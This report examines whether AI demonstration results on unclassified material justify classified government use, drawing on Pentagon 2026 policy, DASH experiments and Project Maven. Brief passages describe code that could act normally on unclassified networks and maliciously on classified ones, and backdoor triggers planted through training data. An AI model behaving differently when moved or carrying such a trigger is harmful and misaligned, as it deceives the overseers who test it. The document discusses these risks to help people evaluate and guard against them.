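# Whether an AI model's unclassified demonstration results carry over to a classified application

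## What a classified application is and why demonstrations come first

Governments classify information when they judge that its disclosure would harm national security, and they keep it on computer networks that outsiders cannot reach. A classified application of an AI system is its use on such a network, with that network's documents, staff and technical limits. The office deciding whether to allow this use has rarely seen the system work on that network. It has usually seen a demonstration, which is a showing or test on unclassified material, typically run by the developer or a sponsor inside government. The office then has to judge how far the result carries over to the classified application.

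Suppose a company sells a tool that answers analysts' questions from a document collection. The tool searches the collection for relevant passages, and a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) writes an answer from them. To demonstrate the tool, the company loads it with public documents, asks it a set of questions in front of officials, and counts the right answers. An intelligence office then wants to use the same tool on its own network, with its own reporting, and the only figure it has is the count from the demonstration.

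Most of the public evidence on such cases is American, so the terms below are too. Much of that evidence concerns the Department of Defense, which has also been called the Department of War since a 2025 executive order.

### Levels, clearances and networks

The United States has three main levels of classified information: confidential, secret and top secret, according to DW's coverage of the Pentagon's AI contracts. The levels reflect how much harm officials expect disclosure to do to national security, from "damage" for confidential information to "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, falls below all three levels but still needs specific safeguards.

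To read classified material, a person needs a clearance, which is the government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust that person with material up to a given level. She also needs a work-related reason to see the particular material (the need-to-know rule) and, for the most sensitive material, admission to a compartment, which is a restricted subject such as one particular method of collecting intelligence. Two analysts with top-secret clearances may therefore have access to different documents. A search tool that respects their permissions searches a different collection for each of them and may give them different answers to the same question. This difference doesn't arise when the tool is demonstrated on public documents.

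Classified and unclassified work also run on different networks. NIPRNet carries the Pentagon's unclassified work and connects to the internet. SIPRNet handles classified information and JWICS handles top-secret material, and both are air-gapped, meaning isolated from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). A model on an air-gapped network cannot reach its developer's public servers or the open web, so a copy of it has to run on computers inside the network.

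For cloud services, the Pentagon also uses a scale of Impact Levels (ILs) to check that hosting environments are safe and comply with its policies. IL5 is the highest authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). IL6 covers information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. IL7 is less clearly defined. DefenseScoop (2026) describes it as the level for top-secret and other highly sensitive information, while Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. In an announcement, "IL7" can be read as "above secret", but it may not refer to a single published standard.

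### Why the first showing is unclassified

Unclassified demonstrations come first in large part because most of the engineers who build commercial models, and most of the outside researchers who know how to test them, have no security clearance. A background investigation can take months, and a newly cleared engineer may still lack the need-to-know required to see the documents on which the system fails.

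Engineers also cannot take the documents out to work on them elsewhere. Restrictions apply even to unclassified information if it is not public. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that software guidance in force since September 2026 bars Pentagon developers from putting non-public department information, including configuration scripts, into a generative AI service unless the service resides on a department system and is approved for use there. Selecting a few documents that look harmless is not safe either, because details that seem unclassified individually can reveal classified information when combined, as former National Security Agency hacker Jake Williams says in the IBTimes UK article. Fortune (2026) describes a handful of infrastructure companies whose business is helping customers use off-the-shelf models on confidential data without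 exposing it. The founder of one estimated the market at about $2 billion.

Public material has none of these problems, and it costs little to use. A sponsor can give the same questions to rival vendors, publish the mistakes, and let anyone check the scoring. A large public test that many people have examined may be a better measurement than a small classified one that only three people have seen, but it measures performance only on public material.

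There are also stages in between. WIRED reported in October 2026 that tools are often tested on NIPRNet, which is unclassified, before they move to the classified networks SIPRNet and JWICS, as The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) relays. Williams told the magazine that code could run normally on the unclassified network and then do something malicious on the classified one. He was describing a risk of sabotage, with no evidence that it had happened. Software can also behave differently after the move without anyone intending it.

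The clearest official statement that unclassified testing comes first dates from March 2026 and concerns training. Until then, models on classified networks could read classified documents but did not learn from them. An unnamed defence official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in accredited data centres, where company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with clearance. The Pentagon would first assess how well the models perform on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. This account relies on one official describing a plan, and it includes no pass mark.

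Running unclassified demonstrations first makes sense as a filter. A model that cannot find vehicles in a commercial satellite image is unlikely to find them in a classified one, so failure on the cheaper test can spare the expense of a classified test. Success is harder to interpret. Suppose the commercial images are mostly sharp, taken from overhead and in daylight, while the classified application involves slanted views or another type of sensor. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it encounters in use. Distribution shift does not always lower performance, because the new cases may be easier or differ in ways that do not affect the model. But evaluators can no longer assume that the old score holds.

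### The push onto classified networks in 2026

This is urgent because the policy is now to move models onto classified networks quickly, without long trials. In a strategy memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) set the aim of deploying the latest models "within 30 days of public release" and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. It also told officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including security authorisations and test and evaluation. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its contractor briefing *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expects the new criteria to shift contract awards towards vendors who update quickly, though it also mentions observed performance.

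The thirty days run from public release. Contract work, security approval, installation and any testing on the classified network must fit within that period, unless some of that work starts before release. When the decision is made, the only performance figures for a new model will probably often be its developer's own, measured on unclassified material.

On 1 May the Pentagon followed with agreements to bring the technology of eight companies onto its classified networks at IL6 and IL7. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. To show the impact of the department's AI effort so far, the release cites GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, which more than 1.3 million of its people had used in five months, "cutting many tasks from months to days". GenAI.mil was then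 a platform for unclassified work, so the department was citing unclassified experience in an announcement about classified networks. It gave no figure for the accuracy of the answers.

Signing an agreement also does not put a working system in place. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in May that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling details. The department did not say when the systems would be available, and DefenseScoop could not determine whether all eight companies had full authorisation for the classified networks.

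Results since then have been uneven. The best-documented case, the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, is unclassified. In June, OpenAI expected to launch in "early July", according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). The launch came on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. The case shows how much time security approval alone can take, even below the classified levels. It is hardly a fair test of the 30-day aim, though, because a vendor's first product on a platform probably needs more checking than a later update.

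GenAI.mil itself may move to higher classification levels. In the summer, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that officials were "looking at" this. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), the article that quotes him, also reports that the platform already hosts technology from seven of the eight companies at IL6 and IL7. That claim fits poorly with Stanley's statement and conflicts with Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), which at the end of August still described an IL5 platform for unclassified work. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with the May agreements.

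Movement on the classified side has been faster than the May reports suggested. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, by 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other vendors' models. Yet the general route onto classified networks remains unsettled. On 27 October, Michael ordered an advisory board to study how commercial vendors obtain authorisation, network access and accounts for classified environments, and whether a common security authorisation is feasible, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

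### Approvals and performance evidence

Those approvals, such as Pentagon clearance for secret data, are judgments about a system's security, but they are easy to mistake for proof that it works.

Before a system goes live on a government network, an official signs an authorisation to operate (ATO), accepting the security risk after reviewing matters such as who can log in, where the data sits, and how administrators log and patch the system. An Impact Level similarly applies to the cloud environment that hosts the system. Military Times relays a former defence official's statement that preparing a model for GenAI.mil involves security testing with the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency. An office may not switch the tool on until all this is done. But if the company in the invented example replaced its language model with one that made up half its answers,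 the encryption, access controls and hosting would stay the same, and so would the grounds for the Impact Level.

Government evaluations of dangerous capabilities can also be mistaken for evidence that a model will do an office's work well, because they do test the model itself and report scores. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation both run such evaluations to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or build a weapon. Skill at breaking into computers is little evidence that the model can reconcile two conflicting reports on a shipment. A reassuring result doesn't show that it can either, since a model may be harmless because it is incompetent. Evaluators may also switch off a model's safeguards to see the worst it can do, in which case they aren't testing the product an office would install.

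Performance evidence is narrower than any of this. It is a comparison between what the system produced and what it should have produced, on cases that someone can describe. Very little such evidence from classified networks is public. Vincent reports that Michael said in September that users of Maven, a military data system from the company Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael was defending the change of vendor at the time and passing on other people's impressions. Users can like a fluent tool that is often wrong, and he gave no measurements to support the claim about speed.

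The Pentagon gave Congress its best-known example from GenAI.mil in May. According to Military Times, the department said nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, work that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. If the figures are right, the time saving is large, but the comparison is with how long such work usually takes, not with a second team that did the same job without the tool. The account also gives no error count for the order. And because the work was unclassified, an office considering a classified application would still need to determine whether the results carry over, even if the example had no other weaknesses.

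The direct remedy is a local test, in which staff test the installed system inside the classified environment on a sample of its real work. The installed system includes the model version and the tools, settings, search index and filters used with it on that network. In the invented example, cleared staff would collect analysts' recent questions, have the tool answer them from the office's own documents, and mark each answer against one that experienced analysts had worked out by hand. This takes time from the people an intelligence office can least spare. The demonstration result already exists and is free to the office, so the office has good reason to find out first how much of it still applies.

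## Stating what the demonstration measured and what the new use requires

An office can start to work out how much of a demonstration result still applies by writing two claims side by side. The demonstration claim is what the result showed about the cases, users and system that people observed. The use claim is what must be true of the system in the classified application to justify using it there. "The tool is 92% accurate" could be read as either claim, because it doesn't specify which questions the tool answered or who asked them.

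In the invented example, the company's tool answered 368 of 400 questions about public documents correctly, which is 92%. Its accuracy varied widely by type of document:

| Type of document | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 280 | 266 | 95% |
| Official reports | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Short field messages | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The company's own engineers asked all 400 questions in the demonstration. Of these, 70% were about news and 5% were about field messages, the brief reports that people send from the scene of an event. The office's use claim is that the tool will correctly answer at least 85% of analysts' own questions, most of which are about field messages.

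The tool's 92% is above 85%, and so is the whole 95% interval around it, which runs from about 89% to 94%. But this interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the 400 questions were drawn at random from a larger pool of similar questions. In fact, engineers chose them, and most concern news. On field messages the tool scored 60%, and because there were only 20 of those questions, the interval is wide, from about 39% to 78%. The office can reweight the three rates to its own source mix (the share of its work that each type of source makes up), but that addresses only one of the differences between the two claims.

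### A score is valid for a stated use

Educational testing has the same problem, since a university that looks at a test score wants to know about something other than the test. One answer is argument-based validity, which Michael Kane set out at length in 2013. On this view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that whoever proposes the use has to lay out each step from the score to the conclusion, and that a more ambitious step needs stronger evidence.

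For the invented tool, the demonstration is some evidence that the results on the 400 questions would carry over to more questions of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence that they would carry over to analysts' questions, to the office's own documents, or to the copy of the tool that the office will install.

A sound, strong demonstration result may not be enough to justify a new use. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss a system that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its results agreed closely with ophthalmologists' judgments on existing photographs, which is good evidence that it can detect the disease in such photographs. This doesn't establish that a particular clinic should use it to guide referrals, because the clinic's patients and image quality may differ. Mukundan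 and colleagues call this a question of external validity, meaning whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows of the intended use. A classified application can differ from an unclassified demonstration in all of these.

Another 4,000 questions from the engineers would narrow the interval around the 92% figure, but would not show whether the figure holds for analysts. Reynolds draws here on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that several rules can fit every observation so far and still give different predictions for the next one. The demonstration fits both "answers 92% of questions about documents like these" and "answers 92% of the questions its own engineers ask about documents like these". Only the first description also covers the questions an analyst would ask.

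### The five fields

To expose such gaps, Reynolds proposes a record with five fields. An evaluator fills it in once for the setting of the original result and once for the intended use:

- The object is the exact thing under evaluation. A language model, the same model connected to a search index, and a memo that a lawyer has corrected are different objects, even if they share a product name.
- The population is the rule that decides which cases count. A label such as "legal tasks" is not enough, because two studies can share the label and have no cases in common.
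- The conditions are the circumstances of operation, including prompts, settings, databases and instructions to users.
- The outcome is what the scorer records.
- The period is the span of time, and of system versions, that the claim covers.

For the invented tool, the two records look like this:

| Field | Demonstration claim | Use claim |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The company's copy of the tool, with an index of public documents | The installed system, with an index of the office's own documents |
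| Population | 400 questions from the company's engineers, 20 of them on field messages | The questions analysts ask in their own work, most of them on field messages |
| Conditions | Engineers who know the tool operate it on the company's computers | Analysts operate it during ordinary work, under the office's access rules |
| Outcome | Share of answers the company marked right: 92% | Share of answers experienced analysts would mark right, before anyone corrects them: at least 85% |
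| Period | The dates of the demonstration | The first six months of use, or until the model version or index changes |

The demonstration and the new use differ in all five rows. Some of the differences may be harmless, but the office needs evidence about each one. Reynolds calls such evidence a bridge between the two settings. For example, if the company had run the same 400 questions on both its own version and the version the office will receive, the results would bridge part of the gap in the first row.

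The outcome row is easy to overlook because both claims give a percentage of right answers. But the company might count an answer as right if it names the right town, while an analyst might also need the date and the name of the unit. The same answers would then get two different scores.

The office has to supply the 85% figure because it knows the consequences of a wrong answer. It should also write the use claim before it sees any local results. Otherwise, it can keep narrowing the claim until the tool passes. Reynolds says that declaring the claim in advance reduces this risk but does not remove it.

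A reader could fairly object that this says little more than that differences matter. Reynolds concedes that Kane's approach already has room for every assumption in the table, and presents the fields as a way to avoid missing one. He also says that researchers still need to test whether evaluators who use such a record make better decisions. The fields can't identify which differences are important, so the office needs someone who knows both its messages and the tool to do that.

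### When two sound findings do not join

An office might have both the company's score and a separate study of how often reviewers catch an AI tool's mistakes. Before combining them, according to Reynolds, it must check whether the two findings connect in a single argument. Kane warned that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step.

His main example is legal research. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a tool that searches for its own texts. Both findings could be true and the reviewed memos still unreliable. If the tool's search misses a controlling case (a precedent that decides the issue) on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos will be defective. Neither finding measures this failure, because the model's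 test did not involve searching and the review study counted only invented citations.

Something similar has happened with commercial legal-research tools. Vendors advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported content) because they drew on trusted legal databases. Reynolds reports that when Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had inferred what the tools would produce from how they were built, without measuring the output.

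Comparing the five fields would show the gap in the lawyers' case, because the two studies record different outcomes. But findings can't always be combined, even when all five fields match. Reynolds imagines several tools that draft memos for the same requests. Tools with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and reviewers catch 90% of all defects. But the low-scoring tools mostly invent citations, which reviewers spot easily, while the high-scoring tools mostly omit cases, which reviewers tend to miss.

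Suppose, for example, that low-scoring tools produce 900 of 1,000 defects and reviewers catch 855 of them. High-scoring tools produce the other 100, and reviewers catch 45. The overall catch rate is 90%, but it is only 45% for the high-scoring tools, which an office would be most likely to buy.

The office needs the probability that review succeeds given both the draft's defect and the tool's score, but the review study provides only the probability given the defect. The office can substitute one for the other if the score doesn't help predict whether review succeeds once the defect is known, a condition called conditional independence. The condition fails here because the score helps predict which kind of defect the reviewer will face.

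Reynolds then describes what a law firm could do instead of trying to join such findings. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario is considering a tool that searches the firm's legal database and drafts one-page memos. The group takes 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee is owed. Lawyers list the controlling cases before the tool produces anything, and scorers count defective memos before and after review. The firm decides in advance that the final defect rate must be below 3% and that no final memo may contain a citation that doesn't lead to a source.

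The results are made up for illustration. On termination clauses, 38 of 200 drafts are defective, but only 1 of 200 final memos is. The 95% upper bound on the final defect rate is 2.35%, so this use passes. On notice periods, 18 of 200 final memos remain defective and two citations don't lead to a source, so this use fails. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results for termination clauses, 2 of 200 final memos are defective and the upper bound rises to 3.11%. Reynolds treats that result as unresolved because the defect rate could be acceptable or too high.

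These verdicts don't depend on the developer's benchmark score. The firm tested one tool, with one benchmark score, on all 400 requests, so the study can't show whether a higher score would have meant fewer defects. In Reynolds's terms, the local evidence replaces the benchmark evidence rather than confirming it. Similarly, an intelligence office that gets a good result from a local test learns that its installed system works on the questions it sampled, but not whether to trust the company's next demonstration.

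### DASH-2 and its successors

The Air Force's DASH-2 experiment (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) shows how hard it can be to fill in the five fields from public accounts. In August 2025, six industry teams and one military team worked at an unclassified site in Las Vegas on software for battle managers, the personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and that its accuracy was "on par with human performance" after two weeks of development.

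Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he described the errors as subtle and gave no error rate. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his caution with the enthusiasm of the official release.

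Both statements can be true, because software can be "on par" with people who often produce plans that are not "viable," or workable. Henley does not give the human accuracy rate, which is needed to judge how good "on par" was. It is also unclear whether the accuracy figure describes the software alone or people working with it, since the final demonstrations compared human-only teams with human-machine teams.

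The accounts also describe the task differently. Henley calls it "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Claude spoke of whole courses of action. A weapon that suits the target might still make for a bad plan. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Claude gave the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

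Weather may explain part of the disagreement. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account of the 2025 series, says that limits in the simulation prevented the organisers from fully integrating weather, so people added its effects by hand. A general who considered clouds would reject the plan, even though a scorer who ignored them would mark the infrared weapon as a good match. This is a guess, because the public accounts do not include the scoring rules.

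Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for only about 20 problems. Reynolds points out that repeated outputs do not create new cases, so the thousands of solutions are weak evidence of performance on a new problem. The teams had also practised on wargames that resembled the Air Force's baseline and received feedback from operators before their final presentations, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it makes the final problems a less independent test.

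In the official account, Henley reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm "would have raised" the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Any claim about that algorithm's performance in the demonstration should use 70%, because the higher figure is an estimate of how a different version would have performed.

A careful claim about the DASH-2 demonstration is that, in August 2025, two-week-old prototypes were about as accurate as people on roughly 20 unclassified problems, under an unpublished scoring rule. A claim that a system is fit for use on a classified command network would have to specify how often it must produce workable plans with real weapons data, real weather and battle managers operating the software. Claude said that a system for actual use would need more than two weeks of coding, and he did not suggest that the prototypes were ready for such use.

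The next experiment, DASH-3, began in September 2025 and produced more precise figures. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of their options viable and tactically valid. The best software tool scored 97%, according to DVIDS. This is a much stronger result than parity, but the account does not give the other tools' scores.

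The experiment's director, Col. John Ohlund, added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. The operators were also used to real command networks and performance data, but these are classified, and getting new software certified for the networks could have taken months, so the experiment used unclassified approximations. The team behind the 97% tool had also put all the briefing data into a consistent format and reworked the spreadsheets and written guidance so that its software could use them.

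The 49-point gap could shrink on a classified network. Operators might do better with familiar systems and data, and the software might do worse if no cleared person had time to prepare the data so thoroughly. The gap could also persist, since two weeks is little development time. The DASH-3 results don't show which is more likely. Ohlund said that none of the six industry tools was ready for operational use.

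Later public accounts have not filled the gap. After a related experiment in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was "ongoing" and that early trends showed faster decisions. A photo caption from the July 2026 experiment, in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration in Latest* (2026), describes an unclassified set-up designed from the start to move AI capabilities securely to classified command networks. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* relays a similar statement from an Air Force officer about capabilities "validated during the exercise" but gives no accuracy figures.

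### Records to request from the demonstrator

The organisers of a demonstration usually hold much of the information that their announcements leave out. An office should ask for at least five records:

- Item-level results, meaning the question, the tool's answer and the mark for every single test question. Without them, the office in the invented example would see 92% and never learn about the 12 out of 20 on field messages. Averages can also conceal changes between runs. In one dataset that Reynolds cites, adding irrelevant text to test questions typically moved average scores by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average.
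- An account of how the demonstrator chose the questions, including any it dropped and any that resemble those its developers practised on.
- All failed and repeated runs. If the company ran its 400 questions five times and presented the best run, 92% is too flattering a summary.
- The exact system version, with the model, prompts, settings, search index and filters. The developer should also state which later changes would invalidate the result.
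- The names or roles of the people who operated the tool and marked its answers, with any instructions they received and any preparation they did on the data.

The office will probably have to ask for these details, because even public evaluations often omit them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 reported results covering 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. Developers' own reports omitted more than outsiders' reports did. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a score, so there was usually no second party's score to compare it with. These figures concern public benchmarks, and a government sponsor may keep better records of its own demonstrations.

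Because the demonstration used unclassified material, security rules should rarely stop a company from sharing these records with the office, but commercial secrecy might. In that case, Reynolds suggests controlled access, an independent auditor or sufficiently detailed derived data. If the company still can't establish which version it ran, the office should enter "unknown" in the object field and treat any claim that depends on the version as unsupported, even if the product has kept the same name.

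## How a change of sources changes performance

Even complete records from the company could confirm only that the tool answered 368 of 400 questions about public documents correctly. The office's own sources (the documents, messages, images or sensor data a system works on) may differ from those documents in several ways, and each difference affects the score in its own way. The office can estimate some of these effects from the demonstration records alone, but it can find others only by trying the tool on its own material.

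### Mix, vocabulary and meaning

Even if every document is of a familiar type, a tool's score can fall because more of the questions concern the types it handles worst. The invented tool did worst on field messages, and more than half of the office's questions concern them. If the tool still gets 60% of those questions right, its overall accuracy will be below 80%, even if it answers everything else perfectly.

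Correcting a score for a new mix of sources is simple arithmetic, but it assumes that the model's accuracy on each type of document stays the same. That accuracy may change if, for example, the new documents contain unfamiliar vocabulary.

A public field message might read "Two missile launchers seen near the northern bridge at 06:30", while the office's version might read "2X TEL OBS VIC BR14 0630Z". TEL stands for transporter-erector-launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a missile, and VIC means "in the vicinity of". A language model may be able to interpret both abbreviations because they appear in public military writing. But it can't work out that BR14 is the office's label for the northern bridge unless it receives a document that links the two.

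A label such as "BR14" for a northern bridge can cause two failures. Many search programs convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program that learned to do this from public text has little basis for giving "BR14" and "northern bridge" similar numbers, so a question about the bridge may not bring up the message. Even if the message does come up, the model may misread it. Message formats can also cause errors, because search programs usually cut documents into short passages, and a cut between a message's header and its body can leave the model with a sighting but no date.

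*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from an institution's private databases. A user asks for all rooms in the "Stata building", but the table of rooms identifies buildings only by number. To answer, a program has to find another table, match "Stata building" to the Ray and Maria Stata Center, and read its number, 32. If the office has no such table and its analysts just remember what BR14 means, the tool has nothing to look up, and a written glossary may help more than a better model.

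Meaning can also change while the vocabulary stays the same. Let *x* be a question together with its documents, and *y* the right answer. A new source mix or a new abbreviation changes P(*x*), the distribution of inputs the tool receives, which statisticians call covariate shift. If the same *x* now has a different right answer, P(*y* | *x*) has changed, which they call concept shift.

The word "likely" is an example. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, assigns it a probability of 55–80%, while newspapers assign it no fixed range. Suppose a report describes an attack as "likely", and a user asks the tool how probable the attack is according to the report. If the tool answers "about 90%", a scorer might accept that for a news article, but it is wrong under the directive. Concept shift is hard to notice because the documents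 look familiar. Reading a sample of them won't reveal it, so the office needs people who will mark the tool's answers by the office's own conventions.

### Search and conflicting documents

A larger collection can lower accuracy without changing how well the model reads. Suppose the search program passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, and each irrelevant passage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the question better than the right passage. In a collection of 10,000 passages, about one irrelevant passage will rank ahead of the right one, so the model will still receive the right passage. In a collection of a million, about 100 will rank ahead, and the right passage will almost never reach the model.

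Repetition can also cause a search program to miss the right report, even in a small collection. Suppose an office has 200 daily reports on the same bridge, all in nearly the same words, and only one mentions that soldiers removed a barrier. If the program can't tell the reports apart, that one has a 5% chance of being among the ten it passes on. An analyst's access permissions may also exclude the right passage, however well it matches the search.

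A table of right and wrong answers makes these failures look like reading errors. The office can tell the two apart if the tool logs which passages the model received. If the right passage was missing, a better language model would probably not have helped, and the engineers should work on the search.

Demonstration questions also tend to have one settled answer, because scorers need a correct answer to mark against. Field messages about an event in progress often conflict. For example, one message puts a convoy north of a river at 06:00, another puts it south at 06:15, and two more repeat the first. A tool that counts passages will favour the north three to one, although all three northern reports come from the same observer. An analyst would want to know that the reports conflict and that most of them share an origin. If every question in the demonstration had a clear answer, its score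 is no evidence of how the tool handles conflicting reports.

Some sources are deliberately falsified. If an opponent plants a message about a troop movement that never happened, a tool can summarise the message perfectly and still give the analyst a wrong answer. A scorer who compares answers only with the documents would mark that answer correct. Public material also contains deception, but people who write test questions have reason to avoid disputed facts.

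The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a report on testing for the Air Force, covers the equivalent problem for sensors. Camouflage and decoys let an opponent mislead an image recogniser without breaking into any network. The report also describes backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a particular trigger later makes the model fail. An ordinary accuracy test, on public or classified material, could miss such an attack. Testers can't try every trigger, so the report recommends software that monitors the system's performance during use.

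### Answers the model remembers

A language model can answer many questions about public events without reading any documents, because its training text described those events. For example, it may name the city that hosted a 2019 summit even if the search fails to find the right article. The model can seldom answer questions about private material this way, so a demonstration on public documents may overstate how well the tool finds and reads documents.

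To check, the company removes the documents by switching off the search, gives the same model the same 400 questions, and marks the answers by the same rule. It needs no access to classified material. In the invented example, 220 answers are still right. If the tool also answered those 220 questions correctly with the documents, only the other 180 tested its reading. It got 368 − 220 = 148 of those right, or 82%.

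The 95% interval around that 82% runs from about 76% to 87%. The demonstration score was well above the 85% in the office's use claim, but the reading score is slightly below it and too uncertain to establish whether the model reaches 85%.

The assumption about the 220 needs checking, because documents sometimes confuse a model that would otherwise have been right. With 220 right answers in one run and 368 in the other, at least 188 questions must be right in both, so the number of right answers among the 180 reading questions could be anywhere from 148 to 180. Item-level results show the actual number. A total near 180 would also mean that the documents had led the model to get about 32 questions wrong that it could answer without them.

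The 82% has other weaknesses as an estimate of how well the tool reads documents. A model can guess some answers, especially to yes-or-no questions, so the tool may have guessed some of the 220 rather than remembered them. It may also have read the documents properly on questions it could have answered from memory. The remaining 180 may concern more obscure facts, which could make them harder than an analyst's ordinary questions.

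Another test is to change a detail in a document, such as the name of a town, and see whether the answer changes too. If the tool still gives the original town, it is relying on what it learned in training instead of the document. In a classified application, such a tool could give a battalion's old location from public articles even when a classified message reports that the battalion has moved. The company could avoid much of this problem in its demonstration by using public documents published after the model's training ended.

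### Image recognition in new conditions

The best-known military example of failure after a change of sources is an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles. In December 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described how the program failed when testers gave it different images. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

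The program first received data from a sensor looking for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that with the second sensor's data, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

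The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together in what Defense One called "a subtle tweak", so Simpson's remarks don't show which change caused the drop in accuracy. He also didn't give the exact accuracy under the original conditions or the number of images. His account is good evidence that a recogniser can fail badly after such a change, but it is little help in predicting how much accuracy another recogniser would lose.

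An image recogniser attaches a confidence score to each detection, and its developers can adjust these scores so that detections marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. But they make that adjustment using the images they have. According to the National Academies report, models cannot reliably detect when data are unlike their training data. An office may therefore be unable to rely on low confidence scores to reveal a problem.

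Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to apply AI to drone video and later to other data, began with an unclassified demonstration. Kraus (2026) recounts this in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. A colleague of the project's future chief paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. It impressed the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, who approved the project in April 2017.

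Before the end of that year, the team had put algorithms to work on drone footage in Somalia. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found some uses for it. During one raid, an algorithm spotted a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of the software's detections were wrong. Kraus doesn't say that the software in Somalia used the startup's model, so these results don't measure how far one model's accuracy fell, but they do show that a successful demonstration had established little about use in the field.

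*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, gives Maven about 60% accuracy at identifying objects in tests, against 84% for human analysts. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different.

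In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and had the vendors retrain the algorithms.

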